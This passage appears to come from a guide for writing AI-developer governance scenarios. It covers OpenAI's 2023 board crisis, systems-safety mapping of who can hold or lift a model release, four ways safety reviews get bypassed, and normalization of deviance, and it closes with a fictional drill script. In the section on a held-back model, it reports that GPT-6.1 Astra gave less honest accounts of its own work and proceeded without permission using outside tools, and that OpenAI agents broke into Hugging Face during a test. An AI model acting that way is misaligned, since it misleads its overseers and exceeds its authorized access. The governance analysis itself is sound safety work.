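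The directors had somewhat more evidence than the memo, though. They also had their own experience of Altman, including the ChatGPT launch, which didn't depend on Murati's account. They rushed the procedure, but their concerns had built up for a year or more.

OpenAI says that trust broke down and that product safety was not the issue. Taylor repeated this when the review ended, and Toner's testimony about a general pattern partly fits it. The episode still bears on safety, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't rely on him for information about dangerous models. If Murati's claim about the safety board is true, the breakdown in trust had already become a safety problem.

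These readings are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. If the board lost to outside pressure, a developer needs to ask who would support its directors in a crisis. If the board was hasty, it needs a procedure for investigating a chief executive. If the problem was trust, directors need sources of information that don't pass through the chief executive.

### Lessons that other scenarios can reuse

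A board may be unable to use a power it formally holds. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time, but for at least a year Sutskever saw no chance of a majority, and when there was one, the decision lasted less than a week. A scenario in which the board removes the chief executive should therefore specify how many votes that takes, who would run the company the next morning, and what would happen if the main investor objected. If nobody at the developer can answer these questions, the scenario should assume that the power fails.

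Boards also depend on executives for information. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Most of the evidence against Altman reached the directors through one executive's screenshots and another's memo, and without them the board might have had very little evidence. Scenario writers can test for this dependence by asking what the directors would learn about a failed safety evaluation if the chief executive told them nothing. A hotline to the board helps only if someone decides to use it and the directors can check what they hear.

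Finally, staff can defeat a board. OpenAI's employees had no vote, but the company was worth little without them. Their threat to quit was credible because Microsoft was already setting up a team under Altman, and those who held shares also had money at stake. Sutskever had worked with them for years, yet he testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Employees could also use this power for safety by refusing to release a dangerous model. So a scenario has to specify what staff want and know, and it shouldn't assume that they will side with the safety team.

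### Two variants that change one fact

*A dangerous model is awaiting release that week.* On Thursday 16 November, testers find that a new model can walk a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. The safety board puts a hold on the launch, which is due the following Wednesday. Everything else happens as it did in 2023.

By Sunday night OpenAI has its third chief executive in three days, who learned about the model only a few hours ago. The testers have signed the staff letter and are waiting to hear whether they still have jobs. Executives want to show customers that the company is still working. On Wednesday Altman is back, three of the directors who knew about the hold are gone, and the new board has not yet met. The hold can fail without anyone overruling it if a product manager sees the launch date in the calendar and can't find anyone who is sure the hold still applies.

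The danger might instead have saved the board, because staff who saw no good reason for the dismissal might have accepted this one, and some of the 745 might not have signed. But the directors could hardly have published test details that would help an attacker, and a vague reference to safety might have sounded like an excuse. The writer should keep both branches and ask staff which they find more likely. In either case, the developer needs a hold that stays in force when the person who imposed it leaves, and a rule that after a change of chief executive, nothing is released until the new one and the board have read the test results.

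*The board investigates before it votes.* In this variant, the directors spend three weeks interviewing the colleagues named in the memo, then put the evidence to Altman and hear his answer. They still dismiss him, but they publish specific examples to support the decision.

This variant helps to separate two of the readings. If workshop participants think the staff would have rebelled anyway, then haste wasn't the deciding factor and the board's problem was power. If they think most staff would have accepted the decision, better procedure might have been enough. But the vote needed all four directors, so during the three-week inquiry Altman would only have had to win over one of them, which makes Sutskever's secrecy look more reasonable. An inquiry would have made the dismissal easier to defend but less likely to happen. A developer could reduce this conflict by giving independent directors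 a standing right to hire their own lawyers and interview staff without the chief executive's permission.

### What a single case can't support

In 2023, OpenAI had an unusual structure, with a non-profit board whose independent members owned no shares. It has since restructured. A similar crisis would unfold very differently at a company with one controlling shareholder. The case works best as evidence that a particular sequence of events can happen, and the writer then has to argue that it could happen at the company in the scenario.

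Developers can also infer almost nothing from this case about how often such disputes occur or end in failure, because outsiders only learn about disputes that leak or reach court. They know about this one because the board announced the dismissal, the staff rebelled in public, and a wealthy competitor sued. If ten boards confronted their chief executives over safety, and nine prevailed privately while one failed in public, outsiders would see one confrontation and one failure. Many other boards may have given way before anyone called a vote. Developers can correct for this internally by filling in the same nine fields for their own disputes that never became public, including those in which the safeguard worked.

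## Mapping who can approve, halt and overrule

OpenAI's 2023 crisis gives scenario writers one chain of events. Other failures have yet to happen, and workshops that try to imagine them tend to fall back on recent news. Systems-safety engineers, who study accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, work more methodically. They diagram the organization's decision-makers, list the actions each can take and the information each receives, and then ask how every action could go wrong.

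In the engineers' vocabulary, a head of testing who can ask for a hold on a release is a controller. The release is the process she controls, and asking for a hold is her control action. Her feedback is the information that reaches her, such as test results and the launch date. Her process model is her picture of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date.

She can fail without anyone behaving recklessly. Perhaps the results reached her late, or she thought a colleague had already stopped the launch, or she asked for the hold and her request went unanswered. By listing the same items for everyone involved in a release, a writer can find many possible breakdowns, including mundane ones that nobody would have thought of. The map also records decision rights, meaning who may approve, delay, halt or overrule a given decision, on paper and in practice.

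### Three methods for finding the weak points

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three such methods to a developer that uses an AI coding agent on its own software. The developer is a composite based on safety frameworks, other company reports and the law. Much of the analysis concerns technical monitoring of the agent, but the methods work equally well for decisions about release.

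STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) suits an organization the analyst knows only from documents. The analyst treats the published rules as a design and checks whether someone is responsible for each action, whether that person gets the information they need, and whether people with overlapping duties coordinate. If the documents leave something out, the analyst records a gap rather than guessing. The analyst then compares the design with outside evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

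STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts with the losses the company most wants to avoid. The analyst draws the map, then asks of each control action what happens if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it stops too soon or goes on too long. For each harmful answer, the analyst looks for causes. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 causes, checked them, and grouped them into 35 patterns. Several are purely organizational, such as one in which the controller knows the safe action but would suffer personally for taking it.

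Analysts use FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to find risks that can arise even when nothing has failed. Ordinary work varies from day to day, and the analyst asks what would happen if several tasks were done poorly, but still acceptably, at the same time. A hurried review, a vague instruction and an outdated rule might be harmless individually but dangerous together.

The researchers recommend using the methods in this order because the gaps STECA finds show where an STPA map rests on assumptions, and FRAM then shows how a sound design can decay.

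### What the published rules leave blank

The STECA analysis produced a 21-row table, with each row listing a controller, an action, the process it affects and the feedback the controller gets. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points where the published description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about how rules are enforced, but much less detailed about who writes and updates them.

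Four actions had nobody named to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, which SB 53 requires, and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat

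The researchers acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these jobs without publishing the names. A scenario writer inside a company can find out in an afternoon by asking people who would do each job. If two managers name each other, the writer can use that confusion as the first cause in a scenario.

The study also found that a senior safety officer can authorize temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the documents name no one who can withdraw it. According to another row in the same table, the officer can restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling, so the gap is limited to withdrawing a model that people are already using. Withdrawing a model is likely to be harder than refusing to deploy it, because staff or customers depend on it by then.

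The table has two other gaps that matter for release decisions. It lists no feedback for the safety officer's decisions, so a reader can't tell what the officer would know when making them. It also leaves out the chief executive and the board, since the model's 15 controllers range only from automated filters to the safety officer. That omission is defensible in a study of coding agents, but anyone using the map for a scenario about releases would need to add both.

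### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published policies and for halting development in eight. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both. Someone has to judge whether a condition applies, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and hedge important steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider".

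OpenAI defines these powers more clearly than most developers do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered release and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

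Most lines on the map lead back to the chief executive, who appoints the advisory group's members and chair, chooses whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms, funds the safeguards and decides on the release. The board committee also gets its reports from the leadership, a problem similar to the one OpenAI's directors had in 2023. One route bypasses the leadership, since any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A scenario about a buried warning therefore has to explain why no employee asked, or why the answer never reached a director.

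Who can reverse a decision is less clear. OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework before its restructuring, and it now has two boards, one for the non-profit foundation and one for the company beneath it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board but covers safety practices across all of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right", which includes halting a release. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. If a launch is hours away, it matters a great deal whether the committee can stop it alone or has to convene the whole board.

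In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for decisions about deployment, but sets its own procedure for updates. OpenAI's lawyers manage the updates, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", though the procedure doesn't explicitly give the committee a vote. OpenAI publishes a log of material changes within 30 days. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same route as a release decision, so the chief executive has the final say over rules that bind their own decisions, unless the board intervenes.

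In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

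In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But it still applied that framework when it confirmed Astra's status on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and no replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post from that month, describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to outside customers. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 wording, under which the group reviews every covered release. The post also says OpenAI holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so holds do happen, at least when the leadership supports them.

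Anthropic gives a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal role in safety decisions. Carlucci and colleagues also list, from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), an anonymous channel for reporting non-compliance, oversight by the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. A body that chooses directors can change a company's course over months or years, but it can affect next week's release only if it sees the test results beforehand and someone has to listen to its objection. A scenario set at Anthropic should establish what the trust sees, when it sees it, and whether the board or anyone else can reverse the officer's decision.

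In the same revision, Anthropic rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The weaker commitment leaves more to the judgement of whoever holds the decision rights.

For Google DeepMind, the study cites version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework on governance but names no officer or committee from it. Stelling and colleagues gave both Google DeepMind and OpenAI 0% for having an executive risk officer. Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company, so its map needs an extra layer showing whether a hold placed by its safety staff stops a Google product team from shipping a model, and which Google executives could overrule the safety staff. A writer who can't find this in the documents should ask the people concerned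 before inventing an answer.

### Working through a hold on release

Asking the four STPA questions about one box on the map can produce several scenarios. Suppose a fictional developer's head of testing can place a hold on a release, and the head of product can lift it once its condition is met.

| What goes wrong | What follows | An organizational cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody places the hold | The dangerous model goes out unfixed | The head of testing expects a delayed launch to cost her a promotion, so she reports the result as "worth watching" |
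| She places a hold without cause | A harmless model is late, and executives take her next warning less seriously | The testers missed a real danger last year and now treat every odd result as an emergency |
| The hold comes too late | Customers already have the model | A committee must approve each hold, and it meets once a week |
| Someone lifts the hold too soon | The model goes out with the fix half finished | The head of product can lift the hold without showing anyone that its condition has been met |

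The first three causes adapt patterns from the study: misaligned incentives, over-correction after an earlier incident, and procedural delay. The fourth has no counterpart there, because the study leaves that column blank for every unsafe action it lists. Most of those actions, such as shutting down a program, are over in an instant, but a hold can last for weeks, and somebody may want it lifted throughout that time.

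A needless hold can lead to a missed one later. Carlucci and colleagues include a pattern in which a false alarm erodes trust, so that people become less likely to issue or obey the next justified order. A writer could therefore open a longer scenario with the second row and end it with the first. The remedy is to make holds easy to place and quick to review, so that a mistaken one delays work by only days and doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

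The easiest failure to check for is a hold that comes too late, because the company needs only a calendar. Suppose testing ends ten working days before the launch. The testers need three days to analyse the results and two to write them up. The report may then wait five days for the committee's next meeting, and the chief executive takes another day to decide. The hold therefore comes after 11 working days, one day after the launch, even though everyone did their job and nobody objected. If the head of testing could impose a provisional hold as soon as the analysis was finished, it would come seven working days before the launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this problem by allowing an urgent review when a severe risk develops quickly.

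The fourth row becomes a scenario once the writer fills in the details. On 3 March the head of testing places a hold on a launch until a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. By 17 March it blocks 94%. The head of product has scheduled the launch for the 20th, and the hold notice she sees lists only "filter improvements" as the condition. The engineers correctly tell her that they have improved the filter, and she lifts the hold. She had the authority to do so, but the feedback she received was incomplete and she misunderstood the situation. A better filter might have helped, but so would a notice that included the 99% threshold, or a rule that the head of testing must countersign.

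Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The condition for resuming is loosely defined, since OpenAI writes that standard itself and the leadership that wants development to resume makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough. A scenario about OpenAI could plausibly have the company lift a hold too early at this point. This isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so, and it announced stronger safeguards when it gave Astra Critical status.

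STPA also covers correctly placed holds that have no effect. Two of the study's patterns are an action aimed at the wrong target and an action that has to pass through an intermediary. In a release, the hold might name one version of the model while the product team ships another, or a cloud provider that already has a copy might not receive the order. A writer should therefore trace each hold all the way to the person who would switch off access.

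### How safeguards weaken together

The map so far is static, but companies keep adjusting their rules. In Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM analysis, one function, setting and maintaining policies, shapes all the others. The safety team, leadership and security staff set the instructions developers follow, the limits on the AI agent, the requirements for human review and the thresholds for alerts. If policy-setting becomes more lax, so does every safeguard that depends on it.

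The researchers call this correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and seldom cancel them. They remove alert rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of work to review grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and growing trust in the model, and all reduce the margin for error.

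This is easy to miss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four safeguards each fail to catch one problem in ten. If they fail independently, one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. Now suppose gradual changes raise each failure rate to one in five. Whoever is responsible for any one safeguard sees its failure rate double, which may not seem alarming, but the combined rate rises to one in 625, 16 times as high. Even that is probably optimistic because, like the bank's controls, the safeguards may fail together.

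The same drift could weaken release decisions. Testers might waive a test because the last three models passed it, the launch committee might start approving routine updates by email, and a manager might let the product team choose which updates count as routine. Drift can happen without bad intent or a dramatic meeting, so a scenario built on it may be easier to discuss in a workshop than one built on an override, though harder to make vivid.

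A new model can open the same gap immediately. The researchers describe a company that upgrades its model but leaves its safeguards calibrated to the old one, so the rules no longer fit even though nobody has relaxed them.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened published commitments between versions of their frameworks without clearly justifying the changes. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a log of changes. OpenAI has promised to publish such a log for its governance framework, which should help if the log also includes small changes and exceptions.

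To detect drift, someone has to look at the rules as a set, because reviewers who approve exceptions one at a time have no reason to notice how many have accumulated. The study suggests tracking the number and age of open exceptions, and how the volume of work compares with the reviewers' capacity. For releases, a developer could also track the number of waived tests and the share of launches that skipped a full meeting. It could compare these figures with a fixed baseline every quarter, because comparing each quarter with the previous one would hide a slow decline.

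### Where a map can mislead

FRAM is meant for work as people actually do it, but public documents describe work as its planners imagine it. Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of their patterns occur at a real company, and they give no probabilities because they lack operational data. Their 21 rows are therefore useful as questions to ask inside a company, but they are poor evidence that any particular company is badly run.

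The way an organization actually works can differ greatly from the way it was planned to work, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when they used their power to dismiss the chief executive. A writer should draw the formal map first, then interview the people on it about the last time they used each power, and mark any power that nobody has used. An unused power may still be effective, but a scenario shouldn't rely on it without some other reason to think it would work.

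Analysts also draw different maps because they have to choose where the organization ends, who counts as a controller and which causes belong together. The researchers present their own results as one defensible version among several. They also used a language model, whose suggestions may have biased which causes they considered. One simple check is to have two people draw the map separately, preferably one from the safety team and one from product. If they disagree about who can lift a hold, the ambiguity probably exists in the company itself, and it is better to discover it in a workshop than during a launch.

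Another limit of FRAM is that it assumes people are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it won't reveal an executive who is deliberately working around a safeguard. STPA handles this better because its list of causes includes falsified feedback. An analyst who suspects deliberate evasion should go through the map again and ask who could change each piece of information before it arrives.

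## Writing the case where safety staff are overruled or bypassed

A map of decision rights shows who can stop a dangerous release. If nobody stops it, the scenario has to explain how the company got past them. "Management ignored the safety team" is too vague, because it could describe at least four events, and each needs a different fix.

### Four ways past the reviewers

| Version | Who acts | When it happens | Trace it leaves | Safeguard it disables |
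|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection rejected | A tester objects, and an executive with more authority proceeds | At the release decision | A test report, and usually messages or minutes about the refusal | The hold |
| Review skipped | A manager or executive decides that this model doesn't need a review | Before the reviewers start or finish | A scheduled review with no result, perhaps with a claim that someone approved the exemption | The review |
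| Reviewers not told | A product team or partner company releases a model that the reviewers don't know about | Outside the normal release process | Server records, but nothing in the safety team's files | Every check that starts with the reviewers |
| Rule rewritten | Whoever controls the safety framework changes a threshold or removes a category of risk | Often months before the release | A new version of the framework, and possibly a log of changes | The standard that would have justified an objection |

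A tester whose objection was rejected knows what happened and can take it to the board or a regulator. She will probably notice a skipped review, since the model was on her calendar. If nobody told her about the model, she can't object to it. If the company has changed its standard, she might get an alarming result and still correctly report that the model meets it.

A company can make it harder to overrule safety staff by requiring a second person's consent. It can prevent skipped reviews by having its release software block any model that lacks the reviewers' electronic signature. Reviewers who might not be told about a model need a list of every model in use, taken from server records rather than from the product teams. The simplest protection against rewritten rules is to hold each model to the rules that applied when its testing began. Each of these fixes does little about the other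 three problems.

The difference between overruling and bypassing safety staff also affects estimates of how many dangerous models are released. A log of holds and overrides helps a company estimate *r*, the probability that it releases a model despite an alarming result, but the log records only rejected objections, not skipped reviews. Suppose it shows that the company ignored one alarming result in 20 (*r* = 0.05), and that tests catch 90% of dangerous models (*d* = 0.9). The formula (1 − *d*) + *d* × *r* then gives about 14.5% of dangerous models released unfixed. If one dangerous model in ten also skips its review, *d* falls to 0.81 and the figure rises to 23%, but the log looks the same. The company can find the missing reviews by comparing its list of releases with its list of reviews.

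### How a broken rule comes to seem normal

An executive who knowingly risks other people's lives is easy to write but often unrealistic. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and found that the people who authorized the launch were competent, experienced and convinced that it was safe. She developed the concept of normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety rule without harm and come to see this as normal.

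Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this idea to AI developers. They draw four mechanisms from research on organizational failures:

- Production pressure makes people want to remove anything that slows a release, and gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. At AI developers, the pressure comes from rival companies and from competition between the United States and China.
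- False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, the company trusts both the model and the tests more, and stricter standards for the next model become harder to justify.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it even though nobody is hiding it. Testers, product teams and executives work in separate groups, and a finding can get lost on its way up.
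- Independent oversight erodes as inspectors and the companies they inspect grow used to cooperating. AI developers mostly define, run and enforce their own safety tests, so there is less independence to lose.

Each mechanism suits a different version of the scenario. Production pressure most naturally leads to a rejected objection, and false assurance most naturally leads to a skipped review. Structural secrecy can keep reviewers from ever hearing about a model, and weak oversight makes it easy to rewrite a rule.

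A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every release carried a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe, a company would still have about a 60% chance of making ten releases without one. AI developers have even less reason for confidence because each new model can do things that previous ones couldn't.

### *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held an emergency teleconference with NASA and argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters could fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

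Engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back, people took its return as a sign that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. According to Barkett and colleagues, the burden of proof gradually reversed. NASA had once required evidence that a flight was safe, but by that night the engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

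This reversal matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is before a launch. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. A company that releases models only when that chance is below 5% will hold this one, while a company that holds models only when testers are at least 90% sure of the danger will release it. A writer can show the change by having executives stop asking "How do we know it's safe?" and start asking "Can you prove it isn't?"

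The same reversal can occur in a plan that looks cautious. Many developers release a model in stages, starting with a few users. If the model moves to the next stage unless someone demonstrates harm, the burden of proof is already on the person who wants to stop.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better model for slow compromise and weak oversight. Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it modified the existing 737, which also spared airlines expensive simulator training. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. During development, the company gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of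 the FAA, the US aviation regulator. When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing also told regulators the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, even though the MAX version differed in important ways. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it skipped a test because an earlier model had passed.

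These cases show how a breakdown can unfold, but not how common breakdowns are. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented exhaustively, which leaves out organizations that drifted without an accident or noticed the drift in time. They also cite a review of 33 studies, covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalization in every sector. That evidence is broader, but researchers looking for normalization tend to study places where they expect to find it.

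Barkett and colleagues concede that their observations of AI developers, such as revised safety policies, would also fit companies learning from experience. As a partial check, they propose treating revisions that follow new safety findings as signs of learning and revisions that follow competitive events as signs of normalization. This will be hard to apply in a year when findings and rival launches both arrive every few weeks.

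The industries also differ. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, whereas AI testers often can't tell whether odd behaviour is a warning or just noise. But AI developers think about these dangers more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and they employ substantial safety teams. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it, an option NASA lacked after lift-off. The analogy is therefore strongest for the decision to launch and weaker for what happens afterwards.

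### What is known about OpenAI

Most of the public evidence of bypassed or shortened reviews concerns OpenAI and dates from 2022 to 2025. Much of it is secondhand.

The earliest account involves a partner company, Microsoft. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a *New Yorker* investigation found that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. The test reportedly bypassed a joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, but it is a single source, so a writer should label the episode as claimed. If the account is right, OpenAI's executives didn't need to overrule anyone, because another company had the model and could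 release it.

Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo to bypass the safety board. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* adds that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who was in charge of legal matters, and found that his account didn't match. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI's general response to Musk's lawsuit was that he mainly wanted to undermine a competitor, which may be true but doesn't answer Murati's claim. It is still unclear whether the model skipped its review. The most useful detail for a scenario is that Murati checked with Kwon, because a false exemption works only if nobody checks it with the person who supposedly granted it.

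In 2024, The Decoder covered reports that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. An article reposted on currentday.pages.dev says the company invited staff to the launch party before testing began. It also quotes a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who said the company had met its obligations but admitted that the schedule was tight and that its approach "was just not the best way to do it". A week is about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice, written later, treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

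The Decoder saw two possible explanations, that OpenAI was acting recklessly or that its managers thought the dangers of current AI were exaggerated. Either could be true even if nobody rejected an objection. A writer who uses this case should describe a review that was given too little time, rather than add a confrontation that nobody has reported.

The best-documented rule change came in April 2025, when OpenAI downgraded the risk of model output that affects users' beliefs and left it largely to its terms of service. This had been one of four kinds of risk on which OpenAI's 2023 framework scored models, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher at another organization found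 it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Either way, a tester who found an unusually manipulative model after the change would have had a weaker basis for asking to hold its release.

A less noticeable revision changed how information reaches the board. In 2023, OpenAI said its new Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. Under the 2025 framework, leadership reports to the board's committee instead, so directors now depend more on the people whose decisions they can reverse.

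It would be unfair to assume from these past events that OpenAI still works the same way. It created the advisory group after the GPT-4 Turbo episode. In 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it introduced faster monitoring and required engineers to use stronger security when testing.

### A model that OpenAI held back

The clearest counterexample is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly.

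GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to proceed without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, so the decision probably had a commercial cost.

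This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can affect a major release, but much weaker evidence that *r* is zero. Suppose a writer thinks it equally likely that a company acts on every alarming result and that it ignores one in five. Seeing the company act on one result raises the probability of the first case only from 50% to about 56%. Even 56% is too high, because companies announce the models they hold back but have little reason to announce the objections they reject.

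The timing also favored the hold. Earlier that month, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development and Altman had agreed. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models after an incident with a different model. The safety staff may have faced no opposition. A hold that the chief executive dislikes, in a month without embarrassing headlines, would be better evidence of who decides.

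Cancelling a public release also doesn't determine what happens inside the company. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. Two weeks later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing.

### When it is right to overrule the safety team

Safety staff can be wrong. An alarming result may come from a faulty test, and testers usually see the danger of a release more clearly than the downsides of a delay. Sometimes the delay is unsafe, for example if the new version fixes a security flaw in the one people are using. A company also can't treat every anomaly as an emergency. Barkett and colleagues write that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled minor anomalies informally before the 1979 accident because treating each one as a potential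 crisis was unsustainable.

So a scenario shouldn't suggest that every override is a breakdown. It also shouldn't judge an override by how things turned out, since a reckless decision usually ends without disaster and a careful one can go badly. The writer can instead ask whether the decision met four conditions at the time:

- *Reasons recorded.* Before the release, the person deciding wrote down the objection, the reason for proceeding, and what new result would change the decision.
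- *Evidence answered.* The reply deals with the test result. It might identify a flaw in the test, report a second test that contradicts the first, or describe a new safeguard that the testers have checked. A launch date is not an answer, and neither is a clean record with earlier models.
- *Authority proper.* The person had the right to decide under the rules in force when testing began, and informed anyone with the power to reverse the decision while they could still use it.
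- *Reversal still possible.* Somebody can withdraw the model quickly enough to prevent most of the harm, and the company has agreed on what would make them do it.

If any condition is missing, the scenario describes a breakdown, even if no harm follows. The *Challenger* launch doesn't meet the conditions because earlier flights didn't answer the concern about freezing weather and nobody could call the shuttle back. The GPT-4 test in India, if the reports are accurate, doesn't meet the condition on authority. OpenAI's change to its persuasion rules is less clear-cut. The company published the change and had the authority to make it, so Etzioni and the anonymous researcher disagree about whether the evidence supported it.

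Reversal deserves particular care because it takes longer than people expect. In the incident that led to OpenAI's September training pause, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't take back the copies, so an override in that situation needs much stronger evidence.

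Executives could learn to satisfy these conditions on paper. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations can perform risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. Barkett and colleagues recommend answering safety objections in writing and letting staff escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. It would also help if the tester could reply to the executive's answer and someone outside that chain read both. Kroll and colleagues suggest rewarding "curmudgeons", people who criticize almost everything, and one of them would be a good choice for the outside reader.

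### A model passage

When OpenAI introduced its first framework in 2023, it promised to run regular drills to test how well its safety work would hold up under "the pressures of our business and our own culture", Lokmat Times reported. The passage below could serve as the script for such a drill. The company and the numbers are fictional. The passage describes only a rejected objection, so that participants can argue about one failure at a time.

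> The company's framework requires a hold if a new model completes even one of 40 test tasks on growing dangerous pathogens. In January, Model 6 completed one. The launch committee called it a fluke and released the model with an extra filter, and nothing happened. In May, Model 7 completed two, and the committee cited the January decision to release it as well. On Tuesday 6 October, three days before launch, Model 8 completes five. The head of testing asks for a three-week hold so that biologists can check whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. The chief product officer, who has the authority to lift holds, asks whether she can show that the instructions would work. She can't, which is why she wants the biologists. He asks whether the filter is still in place, and it is, but nobody has tried it on Model 8. He lifts the hold and records his reason as "consistent with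 previous releases". The board will get a summary in November that lists testing as complete. By then, two cloud companies will have copies of the model, and their contracts give them 30 days to remove it. On Thursday evening, an engineer runs the five answers through the filter out of curiosity, and it misses two of them. She has phone numbers for the head of testing and the chief product officer, but she doesn't know whether either of them would stop the launch.

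## Writing the loss of key safety staff

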